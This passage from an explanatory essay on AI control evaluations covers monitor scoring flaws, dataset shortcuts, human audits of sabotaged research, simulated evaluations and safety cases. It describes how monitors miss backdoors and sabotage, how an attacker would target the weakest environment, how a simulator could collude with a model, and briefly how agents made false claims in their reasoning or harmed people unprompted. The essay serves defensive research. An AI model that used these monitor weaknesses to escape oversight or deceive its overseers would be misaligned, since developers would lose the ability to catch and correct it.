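Collecting more honest runs does not lower the floor if the monitor keeps using the same few scores. With 7,500 honest runs instead of 75, about 1,100 would probably share the top score, and the floor would still be around 14.7%.

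A monitor with this problem can still have a high AUROC. Suppose a monitor scores 90% of attacks and 10% of honest runs as 1, and everything else as 0. Its AUROC is 0.90, but it has no usable threshold at a 5% budget, because any threshold that catches attacks also flags at least 10% of honest runs.

Reviewers could choose at random among the tied runs. To read 2% of honest runs on average, they would read each top-scoring run with probability of about 0.136 (2/14.7). They would then catch 0.136 × 12.7%, or 1.7%, of attacks. Random auditing would catch 2%, so this monitor added nothing at a low budget.

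The rule for ties can change a better monitor's result by several percentage points. Debsarkar and Nahata (2026), in *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors*, had Claude Sonnet 5 look for backdoors that the same model had written. At a 2% budget, it caught 61% of them when the researchers broke ties at random, and 54% when they flagged only programs above the tied score.

The more dangerous case is an analysis script that sets a threshold for the requested budget and flags every run at or above it. If many runs tie at that threshold, the script goes far over the budget without warning. In early runs by Chally and Jenish, a nominal 2% budget produced actual false-positive rates between 8% and 100%. In one comparison, the false-positive rate was 50% for a monitor that saw only the agent's actions and 25% for one that also saw its reasoning. This difference alone reversed the study's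 main result at that stage.

### Numbers in the scoring instructions

The monitor used so few scores partly because its instructions listed three ranges: 0.9–1.0 if an action was clearly unrelated to the task, 0.5–0.8 if something was suspicious, and 0–0.2 if everything was plausible. All seven scores it used fall within these ranges.

Chally and Jenish call the numbers *anchors*. They deleted the anchors, kept the verbal descriptions, and had the same monitor rescore the same runs. AUROC rose from 0.525 to 0.680, and the lowest reachable false-positive rate fell from 14.7% to 4.0%. When they asked the monitor instead for a whole number from 0 to 100, again without anchors, AUROC was 0.651 and the lowest reachable rate was 1.3%, or one run in 75, the smallest rate measurable in this sample.

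The new scores had fewer ties and a higher AUROC, so they contained more information about which runs were attacks. Adding random digits to the monitor's scores would also have reduced ties, but it would have moved AUROC towards 0.5.

Removing anchors does not make a model use the whole scale. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) studied models that choose training data by scoring it, and found that a scale from 0 to 100 was equivalent to only 7–12 equally used levels. With yes-or-no verdicts, 77–78% of prompts had a tie for the top score.

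The eight-monitor experiment tested whether the anchor effect was general. Its figures for the original monitor differ slightly from the earlier ones because that monitor was rescored under new conditions.

| Monitor | AUROC with anchors | AUROC without | Lowest false-positive rate with anchors | Lowest without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (the original) | 0.507 | 0.674 | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.717 | 0.760 | 29.3% | 2.7% |
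| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.567 | 0.582 | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.471 | 0.545 | 82.7% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.675 | 0.638 | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.473 | 0.545 | 10.7% | 1.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.569 | 0.594 | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.543 | 0.577 | 98.7% | 1.3% |

Removing the anchors raised mean AUROC by 0.049 (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.073). Seven of the eight monitors improved, but only the original monitor's gain was statistically significant by itself. The first experiment found a real effect, but it used the monitor with the largest gain, which was more than three times the average. Stopping there would have badly overstated the effect.

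The change in the floors matters more in practice. With anchors, none of the eight monitors could operate at a 2% budget and only two could at 5%. Without them, five could operate at 2% and six at 5%.

A further comparison tested the effects of the anchors and the width of the scale separately. Averaged over the eight monitors, removing the anchors raised AUROC by 0.031. Widening the scale from 0–1 to 0–100 changed it by 0.008, which could be due to chance.

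The scale can still move individual scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 scales and converted the grades to a 0–100 range. 14.2% of the grades differed by more than ten points from those given on a 0–5 scale. Grades moved more often for work that required a qualitative judgement, as a suspicion score does, than for answers that the model could check. These shifts are compatible with the small effect on AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. A threshold depends on their values, so researchers need to set it again on honest runs whenever they change the scoring instructions.

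The original monitor still performed poorly with better instructions. On the 0–100 scale, it caught 9.3% of attacks at the 2% budget, with an actual false-positive rate of 1.3%. The study's random audit caught 4.7%, by chance well above the expected rate of about 1.3%. Monitoring therefore beat the observed audit result by about five percentage points and the expected one by about eight, both well short of the predicted 15. Chally and Jenish treat this result as exploratory because they chose the new scale after the first one had failed.

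### Counting submissions as success

The usefulness measure failed for a different reason. Chally and Jenish counted an honest run as a success if the agent called the submit tool to finish its task, but the tool accepted any text. In 18 of the 59 runs with a submission, the agent's first submission was just the word "reproduced".

By this measure the weaker, trusted model looked nine times as useful as the untrusted one, with a success rate of 0.480 against 0.053. Stricter definitions reduced the gap but did not reverse it:

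| What counts as success | Untrusted model | Trusted model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submits anything | 4 of 75 | 36 of 75 |
| It names a file | 1 of 75 | 18 of 75 |
| It names a file that it created | 1 of 75 | 6 of 75 |

The untrusted model tended to give up. It submitted nothing in 202 of its 225 honest and attack runs, and in 182 of those it chose to stop, on average after fewer than five of its eight steps. The trusted model usually continued to the limit and declared success much more readily. The measure therefore reflected how willing each model was to submit, which may have little to do with how well it could do the work.

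Even the strictest definition doesn't show that a submitted file triggered the vulnerability, because nobody ran the files. The researchers didn't keep them, so they couldn't check later. The untrusted model may really have been less useful in these short runs, or the ranking may be entirely an artefact.

With these success rates, usefulness appears to rise with the audit budget, from 5.3% without auditing to 7.5% at a 5% budget. Chally and Jenish recommend executing whatever the agent submits. If researchers cannot do that, they should report the two models' success rates separately and check that the untrusted model succeeds more often before drawing a frontier. An agent's report that it has finished and the length of its run are no better substitutes, since both also depend on the agent's habits.

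### Checks that expose these faults

Researchers can easily detect several of these faults from numbers they already have. For example, they can calculate a monitor's lowest reachable false-positive rate before choosing a budget, and report the realised rate next to the nominal one, as in "a 2% budget, realised at 1.3%". If the budget is below the lowest reachable rate, they should first change how the monitor assigns scores.

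Researchers should also report the rate of completed side tasks. In this study, the original monitor's AUROC barely changed when the researchers counted only completed attacks (0.523 for the version that saw only actions), which helps to rule out failed attacks as the main reason for its weak performance.

Monitors sometimes fail to return a usable score. In a small exploratory test, a model with 4 billion parameters gave no usable score for 87–90% of the material, while three other monitors scored all of it. An AUROC calculated from the remaining scores would probably describe only the easy cases. Honest and attack runs can also lose scores at different rates. When Debsarkar and Nahata limited the length of Claude Haiku 4.5's replies, they lost about 50% of its scores for honest programs in one set and 23% for backdoored ones. They later raised the limit and recovered nearly all the scores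 on a smaller set of problems. Researchers should therefore report the share of missing scores separately for honest and attack runs.

If the monitor gets a task wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again, so the confidence interval shouldn't treat 12 runs on the same task as independent evidence. Chally and Jenish therefore resampled whole tasks. A computer draws 25 tasks at random from the original 25, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every run from each chosen task, recalculates the result, and repeats the process many times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

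More runs on the same tasks narrow this interval only slightly, but more tasks can narrow it a lot. The first ten tasks gave an interval from −0.190 to +0.281 for the change in AUROC when the original monitor could read the agent's reasoning. All 25 tasks gave an interval about half as wide, from −0.092 to +0.145.

A monitor can give the same program different scores, and resampling tasks does not capture this variation. When Debsarkar and Nahata had Claude Sonnet 5 score each program twice, the two scores matched only 41–72% of the time, depending on the type of program. The order of the scores was much more stable, but a threshold that depends on the one or two highest honest scores could still easily move between scoring sessions.

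Results can also depend heavily on the choice of monitor. Across the eight monitors, access to the agent's reasoning changed AUROC by between −0.19 and +0.18, and the differences were too large to be chance alone. Someone who tested only one monitor could have concluded either that reasoning helps or that it hurts. The reasoning was also an unreliable record of events. In 11 of the 225 runs, the agent claimed to have read a file that did not exist. All 11 were attack runs, but Chally and Jenish consider that too few to establish a difference between the two modes. Researchers can catch such false claims by comparing the reasoning with the log of executed actions.

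The study tested one agent in one environment. The agent was a small model that rarely finished its main task, its two side tasks were harmless, and nobody had optimised the monitors' prompts. The catch rates are therefore very weak evidence about frontier models. The arithmetic of tied scores applies to any monitor whose scores cluster at the top, but the anchor effect could be much larger or smaller for stronger monitors.

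### Shortcuts in the test data

A monitor can also do well on a test for reasons unrelated to recognising attacks. In a pilot by Chally and Jenish, a phrase from the red team's instructions appeared in the agent's reasoning in 14 of 16 attack runs and in none of the four honest runs. A monitor that read the reasoning could have flagged those 14 attacks just by matching the phrase. The researchers removed the leak before the main study.

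Debsarkar and Nahata found that a classifier could detect many of the backdoored programs by style alone in a public dataset of APPS solutions that researchers had prepared for use with ControlArena. The styles differed because people wrote the honest programs and language models wrote the backdoored ones. The classifier only counted words and pairs of words, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.806 on the standard test set. It did better than 20 of the 24 open models that an earlier study had tested as monitors. The median monitor scored 0.610.

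A second classifier used only each problem's difficulty, description length and number of tests, and none of the code. It reached 0.766 and also beat 20 monitors. This worked because the dataset labelled a problem as backdoored only if the backdoor had succeeded, and backdoors succeed more often when there are few tests. The backdoored problems averaged about 21 tests, and the honest ones about 39.

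Some of the attacks were not valid. A backdoor is supposed to pass the public tests but give a wrong answer on some other input. Of the 172 backdoored programs in the test set, 17 went wrong only on inputs that the problem did not allow, and another seven failed a public test. Removing these programs barely changed the 24 monitors' scores, with a median AUROC gain of 0.010.

Invalid attacks had a much larger effect when the researchers compared attackers. On 99 problems, a Claude Sonnet 5 monitor with a 2% false-positive rate caught 77% of older models' backdoors and 37% of Sonnet 5's, which made Sonnet 5 look like a far stronger attacker. But 40 of Sonnet 5's backdoors were invalid, compared with 14 of the older models'. On the 54 problems where both backdoors were valid, the monitor caught 78% of the older models' and 61% of Sonnet 5's. The gap fell from 40 percentage points to 17, partly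 because the set of problems had changed, and the smaller gap was only just statistically significant.

These results suggest that a high score on this dataset is weak evidence of skill at detecting sabotage, especially for a monitor trained on similar data. They don't show that the published monitors used the shortcuts. The Sonnet 5 monitor apparently did not rely on authorship, because its AUROC hardly changed when the researchers replaced the human programs with honest ones written by Sonnet 5.

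Debsarkar and Nahata recommend reporting the scores of simple classifiers next to every monitor's score, so that readers can see how high a score is possible without understanding the attack. If the classifiers do well, one model should write both the honest and the attacking examples from the same prompt. In five public datasets of agent runs derived from ControlArena, the same models produced both the honest runs and the attacks, but in four of the datasets the length of the record alone still separated the two better than chance, with an AUROC of up to 0.802.

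### Can a human audit settle the matter?

The assumption that reviewers will recognise a flagged attack is probably reasonable for a short program with an obvious backdoor, but much less certain for long, complicated work.

Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, tested how well people audit AI safety research. A human researcher, standing in for a hostile AI system, ran new experiments on ten AI safety questions. The researcher first answered each question honestly, then produced sabotaged versions meant to reach a false conclusion, giving 10 honest and 12 sabotaged transcripts.

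In the study, 25 human auditors completed 104 audits. For each transcript, they received the final report, the code and results, a log of commands and file changes, and two AI-written audits. They could use AI assistants, and they could run experiments with no limit on computing costs. They had 90 minutes of active work per audit. They knew that about half of the transcripts were sabotaged, and for each one they gave a probability of sabotage and up to five guesses about what was wrong.

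The auditors did little better than chance. The median probability of sabotage they gave was 54% for sabotaged transcripts and 40% for honest ones, and their AUROC was 0.59. The 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have had no ability to tell the two apart, or a moderate one. Their average squared error was slightly worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

Finding the cause was even harder. The sabotaged transcripts contained 33 planted faults, and several people audited each transcript, which gave 155 chances to identify a fault. Auditors fully identified the fault in 17% of these cases, partly identified it in another 9%, and missed it in the rest. Sixteen of the 33 faults were not even partly identified by any human auditor.

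If an auditor suspects sabotage but can't locate it, the developer can't repair the research and has only weak evidence that the model is hostile. Honest research also contains bugs and poor decisions, so even finding a real flaw doesn't prove sabotage.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine AI models as auditors, without letting them run experiments. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest AUROCs:

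| Auditor | AUROC | Planted faults fully identified |
|---|---|---|
| Humans with AI assistance | 0.59 | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 32% |

The two models probably identified faults better than the human auditors did, but with only ten research questions, the 95% intervals for the difference between each model and the humans include zero for both AUROC and identification. The human auditors also had help from older models, so the comparison isn't simply between people and machines. Even the better results would leave most of the faults unidentified.

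Several short audits may use reviewers' time better than one long one. For the 17 faults that mattered most to the conclusions, three separate 30-minute audits together scored 39%, with half credit for partial identification. A single 90-minute audit scored 25%. Reaching 39% in practice would require someone to pick the correct diagnosis out of all the guesses. That would be difficult because auditors were only slightly more confident in their correct guesses than in the others.

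A saboteur who can choose when to attack may be harder to audit. After each sabotaged project, the researcher rated how easy the sabotage would be to catch. Neither human nor AI auditors identified any fault in the attacks rated hardest to catch. The auditors were no less suspicious of those transcripts overall, but the comparison rests on effectively two attacks.

### When sabotage is rare

About half of the audited transcripts contained sabotage, so the auditors' flags were right far more often than they would probably be in deployment.

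If an auditor flags every transcript to which they give at least a 50% probability of sabotage, the study's figures are 30 flags in 55 audits of sabotaged transcripts and 17 in 49 audits of honest ones. That is a catch rate of 54.5% and a false-positive rate of 34.7%. Suppose the same rates held for 10,000 transcripts, of which 1% contained sabotage:

- of the 100 sabotaged transcripts, auditors would flag about 55;
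- of the 9,900 honest transcripts, they would flag about 3,435.

If sabotage were rare, only about 1.6% of the flagged transcripts (55 of 3,490) would contain it. In the study, 64% of the flagged audits (30 of 47) were of sabotaged transcripts. Shenoy and colleagues present the 1.6% as an illustration, since people who expected sabotage to be rare would probably flag fewer transcripts.

In most control protocols, reviewers see only what a monitor has already flagged. Suppose a monitor with a 60% catch rate and a 5% false-positive rate reads the same 10,000 transcripts. It flags 60 sabotaged transcripts and 495 honest ones. If the auditors' rates stayed the same on these transcripts, they would confirm about 33 of the 60 and wrongly accuse about 172 honest runs. About 16% of their accusations would be correct, much better than 1.6%, but the overall catch rate would fall from 60% to 33%.

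The effect on a safety score could be just as large. In the earlier example of 100 attacks, the monitor flagged 60 and missed ten that succeeded, which gave a safety ratio of 86%. If reviewers recognised only 54.5% of the flagged attacks, confirmed detections would fall from 60 to about 33. Reviewers would also clear about 14 of the 30 flagged attacks that had succeeded, so undetected successes would rise from ten to about 24. The ratio would then be 33/(33 + 24), or about 58%.

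These are not estimates for ControlArena's coding tasks. A coding task usually has a clear specification, and a reviewer can often test whether the program meets it or whether a password has left the system. The research projects took days or weeks and had no answer key, and a reasonable experiment could still reach a wrong conclusion. The saboteur was also an expert who had already seen the honest result. Auditing code may therefore be considerably easier, although a subtle flaw in a large codebase could be similarly hard to find. The research results apply more to agents that do AI research inside AI companies, the use that worries Shlegeris most.

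Researchers who use ControlArena could measure this step directly by giving reviewers an unlabelled mix of flagged honest and attack trajectories and counting how many of each the reviewers call attacks. Multiplying the monitor's catch rate by the reviewers' catch rate on the flagged attacks would give the share of all attacks that the monitor flags and the reviewers correctly identify.

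## Does a result from one setting hold elsewhere?

Even if a control evaluation has none of these faults, its result may hold only in the setting where researchers ran it. A developer who measures a 90% catch rate on a simulated company's servers wants to know the catch rate on its own systems, where the code, the services, and the agent's tasks and permissions are all different. These differences affect both the attacks and the monitor. For example, they can determine whether the agent can reach a password to steal and whether the trajectory contains any trace of the theft for the monitor to detect.

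According to Olmo and colleagues, developers typically test their monitors in purpose-built settings because researchers can safely execute attacks there. Two examples are BashArena, a setting for agents with extensive privileges, and LinuxArena, which places agents in production software environments. Neither has the same code or tasks as any particular developer's systems, so their results are indirect evidence about those systems.

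Ordinary safety tests have a similar problem. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behavior in agent-safety evaluations and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Hsu and Arnesen link the gap to what the models thought each evaluation was testing. Those beliefs should matter less in a control evaluation, where the red team tells the model what to do. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that test results carry over to real use, or that any error will make the model look safer than it is.

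### Why not test in the real workplace?

Running the attacks in the real workplace would remove the mismatch, but a successful attack there would do real harm. Agents can also take action against real people outside the test when nobody has told them to. UK AISI says this happened during its cyber evaluation and was one of several such cases across the sector.

A developer could instead build a working replica, but this can be expensive or infeasible if the agent depends on many services whose state keeps changing. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) notes that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change something outside the conversation. A faithful replica would have to return the correct result for every call.

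Developers usually have records of agents' earlier work, including the tasks the agents received, the commands they issued and the output those commands returned. They may also have copies of the code from that time. Redwood Research's simulated control evaluations, which Olmo and colleagues introduced in October 2026, use these records instead of a replica.

### How a simulated control evaluation works

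In a simulated control evaluation, a language model takes the place of the computer system. The untrusted model issues commands as usual, but nothing executes them. A run has five steps:

1. The red team gives the untrusted model a real main task from the deployment, together with a side task.
2. The untrusted model makes a tool call, such as a command to open a file.
3. The simulator, a second language model, writes the response that the real system would probably have returned.
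4. The untrusted model reads that response and chooses its next action, and the exchange continues until the run ends.
5. Monitors score the trajectory for suspicion, and a judge, which is also a language model, estimates the probability that the side task would have succeeded.

The simulator works from an honest reference trajectory, which shows an agent doing the same main task without attacking, and a snapshot of the code, which it can read and search. If the untrusted model opens a file in the snapshot, the simulator can copy out the contents, but if the response depends on something these records don't show, such as whether a remote service is running, it has to invent a plausible answer. The researchers also gave the simulator further help, including a sandbox where it could execute commands, but found no material improvement.

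Williams and colleagues had already used simulation to estimate how often a new model would misbehave after release, by having it write the next response in real conversations with an earlier model. That test has to seem real to the model because it measures the model's inclination to misbehave. A simulated control evaluation doesn't, but its technical details must be right, because one wrong file permission can determine whether an attack works.

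OpenAI's forecasts show how much an inaccurate environment can matter. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly.

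### Using LinuxArena as the deployment

Researchers can check a simulation's predictions only where they can also run the attacks. Olmo and colleagues therefore used LinuxArena as a stand-in for the deployment and tested how well simulation predicted what happened there.

The researchers used 1,000 task pairs, spread evenly over LinuxArena's ten environments. Each pair had a main task and a side task that overlapped. For each pair, they collected one honest run, two executed attack runs and two simulated ones. GPT-5.6 Sol was the untrusted model in all the attack runs, with the same instructions whether or not its commands were executed. GPT-6 Astra was the simulator. The researchers had developed the simulator on BashArena and only a few of the LinuxArena pairs, so most of the pairs were new to it.

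For executed attacks, LinuxArena's own scorers determined whether the side task had succeeded. For simulated attacks, another copy of GPT-5.6 Sol judged success, and it could read the code, the definition of the side task and the scoring rules. Five OpenAI models of different sizes, including GPT-5.6 Sol, served as monitors. Each read the whole trajectory and scored it from 0 to 10 three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. They set the thresholds using the honest runs.

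The researchers compared the simulation's prediction of LinuxArena's results with one based on BashArena, where they executed 1,000 attacks using the same untrusted model and monitors. Both are imperfect substitutes for LinuxArena. The simulation uses LinuxArena's tasks and code, but a language model generates the responses, while BashArena gives real responses but uses different tasks.

### Why a correct average is not enough

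The main measure of accuracy in the study is the *root mean squared error*, or RMSE. To calculate it, researchers square each prediction error, average the squares and take the square root:

RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)/n)

Squaring makes every error positive, so an overestimate in one place cannot cancel an underestimate in another. It also gives large errors more weight. One error of 30 percentage points adds as much to the sum as nine errors of 10 points.

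Suppose a company has four environments, and two tests predict how safe its protocol is in each. The errors are in percentage points:

| Environment | Actual safety | Test A predicts | Error | Test B predicts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing system | 95% | 80% | −15 | 86% | −9 |
| Customer website | 90% | 80% | −10 | 85% | −5 |
| Internal documents | 85% | 80% | −5 | 86% | +1 |
| Model-training code | 50% | 80% | +30 | 63% | +13 |

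Both tests estimate the average exactly right, at 80%, but test A has an RMSE of 17.7 points and test B has one of 8.3. Test A does not reveal the weakness in the training code, where a persistent attacker would succeed unnoticed half the time. A model that could choose where to attack would have good reason to attack there, and the company's real safety would then be 50%.

Test A predicts the average safety for every environment, so its RMSE equals the standard deviation of actual safety across the environments. This is also the RMSE of using the safety of one randomly chosen environment to predict the average of all four, which is roughly what a developer does by relying on a single test setting.

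Researchers can therefore measure how much a test reveals about local differences by comparing its squared error with the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The share of variance explained is:

1 − (mean squared error)/(variance)

For test B, this is 1 − 69/312.5, or 78%. Olmo and colleagues use the same formula, after correcting for chance variation between runs.

### How accurate the simulation was

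At a 5% audit budget, simulation predicted the safety ratio (the chance of detecting an attack before one succeeds unnoticed) with an RMSE of 3.6 percentage points for LinuxArena and 10.1 points for BashArena. A ten-point error can be serious when safety is high. If a developer expects a safety ratio of 90% and the true figure is 80%, a persistent attacker's chance of winning is 20% instead of 10%.

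The researchers squared the errors separately for each monitor, so overestimates for one could not cancel out underestimates for another. Simulation also largely reproduced the differences between the monitors and the gain in safety from a larger audit budget. Using simulation to choose a monitor would probably have led to the same choice as executing the attacks.

BashArena predicted suspicion scores particularly poorly. Its RMSE for the average score was 2.82 points on the ten-point scale, compared with 0.26 for simulation. So the same monitors gave very different scores to attacks by the same model in the two settings, which makes it risky to assume that a catch rate from one setting will hold in the other.

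More BashArena runs would probably not have helped much. For a simple average, such as the share of attacks that succeed, Olmo and colleagues split the expected squared error into two parts:

(difference between the true averages)² + (sum of the two variances)/N

N is the number of task pairs drawn for the evaluation, and the same number are drawn for the deployment. A larger N reduces the error due to chance but not the systematic error. If attacks in BashArena really are more or less suspicious than attacks in LinuxArena, running more of them won't remove the difference. Simulation had much less systematic error, so with fewer than 50 task pairs it already predicted safety better than BashArena did with 1,000 attacks.

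The attacks themselves also differed between the settings. The researchers had a model describe the strategy in each attack, grouped similar descriptions, and compared how often each group occurred. They did the same for the reasoning of the attacker and of a monitor. Their measure was the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is a group's share of the executed LinuxArena attacks and q is its share of the attacks being compared with them. D is zero if every group is equally common in both sets, and large if behaviour that is common in LinuxArena is rare in the comparison set. For strategies and for both kinds of reasoning, D for the BashArena attacks was more than ten times D for the simulated attacks. The simulated attacks differed from the executed ones about as much as two executions of the same tasks did from each other.

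Even LinuxArena's own environments were poor substitutes for one another. In a separate comparison, the executed attacks in each environment were closer to simulated attacks in the same environment than to executed attacks from any of the other nine.

This matters most for the attacks that got past the monitors. Olmo and colleagues checked how many of the undetected successes in a second set of executed runs used a type of strategy that a test had already shown to succeed unnoticed. An evaluation using simulated task pairs, as many as in the deployment, covered 90% of these successes, weighted across the monitors. BashArena covered about 8%. The gap was much smaller for the attacker's reasoning, where BashArena covered 79% and simulation 96%. The untrusted model seems to have thought about attacking in similar ways in both settings, but the strategies that worked depended heavily on what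 it found in each one. BashArena was at some disadvantage because the researchers had derived the categories from LinuxArena attacks.

### Where the simulation was wrong

The average rate of successful attacks was almost the same in simulation (25.4%) and execution (25.5%), but this may be because two errors nearly cancelled. On executed attacks, whose real outcomes were known, the judge ranked them very well (AUROC 0.980) but overestimated the average success rate by 3.7 percentage points. If it overestimated simulated attacks by the same amount, their success rate without that bias would be about 21.7%, which would mean the simulator made attacks somewhat too hard.

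The errors were also uneven, with five of the 92 side tasks producing about half of the total squared error in attack success. The average squared error was therefore about 17 times as large for those five tasks as for the other 87, so a typical error was about four times as large.

These figures measure attack success, and the errors in safety may be distributed differently. The pattern is still a problem for anyone who relies on the average, because if the simulator wrongly makes one kind of attack fail, a developer may conclude that the deployment is protected against it.

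Simulation did capture most of the local differences. The table shows the share of variance it explained:

| Differences between | Attack success | Average suspicion score | Safety at a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 80% | 85% | 78% |
| Categories of side task | 87% | Error too small to measure | 95% |
| Individual task pairs | 71% | 89% | Not reported |

The 95% for side-task categories is the most useful result here, because safety varied widely between them. The simulation's systematic error was only 4.6 percentage points, compared with a standard deviation of about 20. A developer could therefore have used simulation to identify which kinds of harm the monitors handled badly.

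The 78% for environments leaves larger errors relative to the differences being predicted. Variance is a squared quantity, so if 22% of it is unexplained, the typical error is √0.22, or 47%, of the standard deviation. Test B in the earlier example also explained 78% of the variance, and it correctly identified the weakest environment but overestimated safety there by 13 points.

A simulation can become more convincing while predicting control results less accurately. GPT-5.6 Sol could barely tell from its own record of commands and responses whether it was in a real or a simulated environment, though a model that compared whole trajectories could still distinguish them somewhat. In an exploratory test, researchers had the simulator criticise its own output. This made the simulated trajectories harder to recognise but worsened the predictions of control results, apparently because the simulator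 had added plausible network trouble that did not occur in the real environment. Researchers therefore have to check predictions against executed attacks rather than rely on how real the transcripts look.

### What the experiment leaves open

All the executed attacks used to test the simulation were run in LinuxArena. Its ten environments vary, but they belong to one project, and a company's internal systems may differ from all of them. LinuxArena also has scorers that establish what actually happened. In a new deployment, someone would have to define success for each side task, and nobody could execute the attacks to check the judge.

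Olmo and colleagues first attempted such a transfer with records of Redwood Research's own agents, which had worked on research and engineering tasks. The simulator continued these sessions from partway through, and a model compared each simulated continuation with the real one. The model wrongly identified the simulation as the real session 41% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The simulated sessions also resembled the real ones much more closely than honest LinuxArena runs did. But none of the sessions contained an attack, so this is evidence that the simulator can imitate ordinary work, not direct evidence about catch rates or safety.

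The result is also limited because all five monitors scored finished trajectories. The study did not test whether simulation predicts when a per-step monitor would raise an alarm.

The experiment also used the same attacker, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same instructions in LinuxArena, BashArena and simulation. The 3.6-point error therefore measures the effect of changing the environment and the judge, but does not include the error that would arise if a deployed model attacked differently from the red team's model. Whether artificial attacks represent the harmful activity that might occur in deployment is an unsolved problem, according to AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026).

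Simulation adds another model that researchers have to trust. A hostile simulator could cooperate with the untrusted model, for example by making a successful attack look like a failure, which would make the deployment appear safer than it is. A developer could use an older, weaker simulator that it has more reason to trust, but that simulator might predict the system's responses less accurately. Researchers have studied a similar problem with monitors that might collude with the model they watch. Olmo and colleagues expect some of the same defences to work for simulators, but they consider these defences underdeveloped and do not yet know how to get reliable results from a simulator that might be hostile.

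It is also unclear how well the predictions would hold up if either team used simulation repeatedly to improve its work. The attacks in this experiment did not come from a long search for weaknesses in the simulator. A red team that tried thousands of attacks and kept the best would tend to select ones that exploit the simulator's mistakes and might fail on a real system. A blue team could similarly tune a monitor to quirks of simulated trajectories. The scores would then improve without a matching improvement in deployment. Olmo and colleagues propose checking for this by testing the results of longer searches on executed attacks that neither team has used.

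Outside auditors face a more practical obstacle, because the method needs a company's private records and code. For chat models, Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 when they started from recent OpenAI conversations and 2.44 when they started from a public collection several years old. They did not test public substitutes for private records of agents' work, where the gap could be larger.

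The undated post *blind deep deployment evals for control and sabotage* suggests that an auditor write a detailed specification for a control evaluation and send it to the AI company, which would run the evaluation on its own systems. The auditor would no longer have to guess what those systems look like, but would have to trust the company to follow the specification and report the result honestly.

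## What can a control evaluation tell someone deciding on deployment?

A developer can learn from a control evaluation how likely a particular protocol is to stop a particular model if it attacks, in conditions like those of the test. The developer still has to decide whether that is good enough to deploy the model, and can set out the reasons in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case organises the evidence so that other people can follow the reasoning and challenge it. It need not be a formal proof or show that the risk is zero, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

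Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split the risk from a scheming model into three probabilities:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable harm, if it schemes)

A developer can argue that any of the three is low. A control evaluation supports an argument about the third, that the safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it. Shah and colleagues would start with the simpler argument that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards, and turn to control once that is no longer true.

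Suppose a developer puts the first probability at 90% and the second at 20%. In the earlier example with a safety ratio of 86%, a model that kept attacking had a 14% chance of succeeding unnoticed, so the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.14, or about 2.5%. Only the 14% comes from the control evaluation. A developer with no good evidence about the model's inclinations would have to set the first two probabilities to 100%, making the overall risk 14%. Balesni and colleagues think the science of alignment is too immature for an argument to rest mainly on the second probability. They also expect numerical estimates made with current methods to be miscalibrated, so they use the formula mainly to organise the reasoning.

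### From the red team's failure to the model's

A safety case based on control depends on an inference with three premises:

1. The red team tried to cause harm despite the protocol, and failed.
2. The red team was at least as good at this as the model would be.
3. The conditions of the test cover the conditions of the deployment.

If all three hold, the model would probably fail too. The red team's best attacks have to work at least as often as the model's best attacks would, much as a game is solved for the attacker's best reply, but the red team doesn't have to find every attack.

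A successful attack demonstrates a weakness, but a developer can conclude less when the red team fails, because an attack it didn't try might have worked. Shah and colleagues make the same point about stress tests of alignment methods, which they consider better at establishing vulnerabilities than guarantees.

### How much a clean result proves

If 299 independent attack runs produce no undetected success, the calculation used earlier for false alarms gives 95% confidence that the true rate of undetected success is below 1%.

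*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean result, with no successful attacks, should change someone's beliefs. The analysis covers red-teaming in general, but it also applies to control evaluations. Suppose a developer wants to know whether attacks succeed 1% or 0.5% of the time. After 458 clean runs, the odds in favour of the lower rate are ten times what they were before. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same change takes about 4,600 clean runs. A few hundred runs therefore provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones, and even less if many of the runs repeat the same tasks.

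How much a rare failure matters depends on what the developer does with the monitor's flags. Suppose 0.1% of attacks succeed unnoticed. A 300-run test has a 74% chance of finding no such success. If nobody acted on the flags, a model that attacked in 10,000 tasks would succeed unnoticed about ten times. But if the monitor flagged 60% of attacks and the developer shut the model down after the first flag, the model's chance of ever succeeding unnoticed would be 0.001/0.601, or about 0.17%. This assumes that reviewers recognise every flagged attack, which the audits of research transcripts give reason to doubt.

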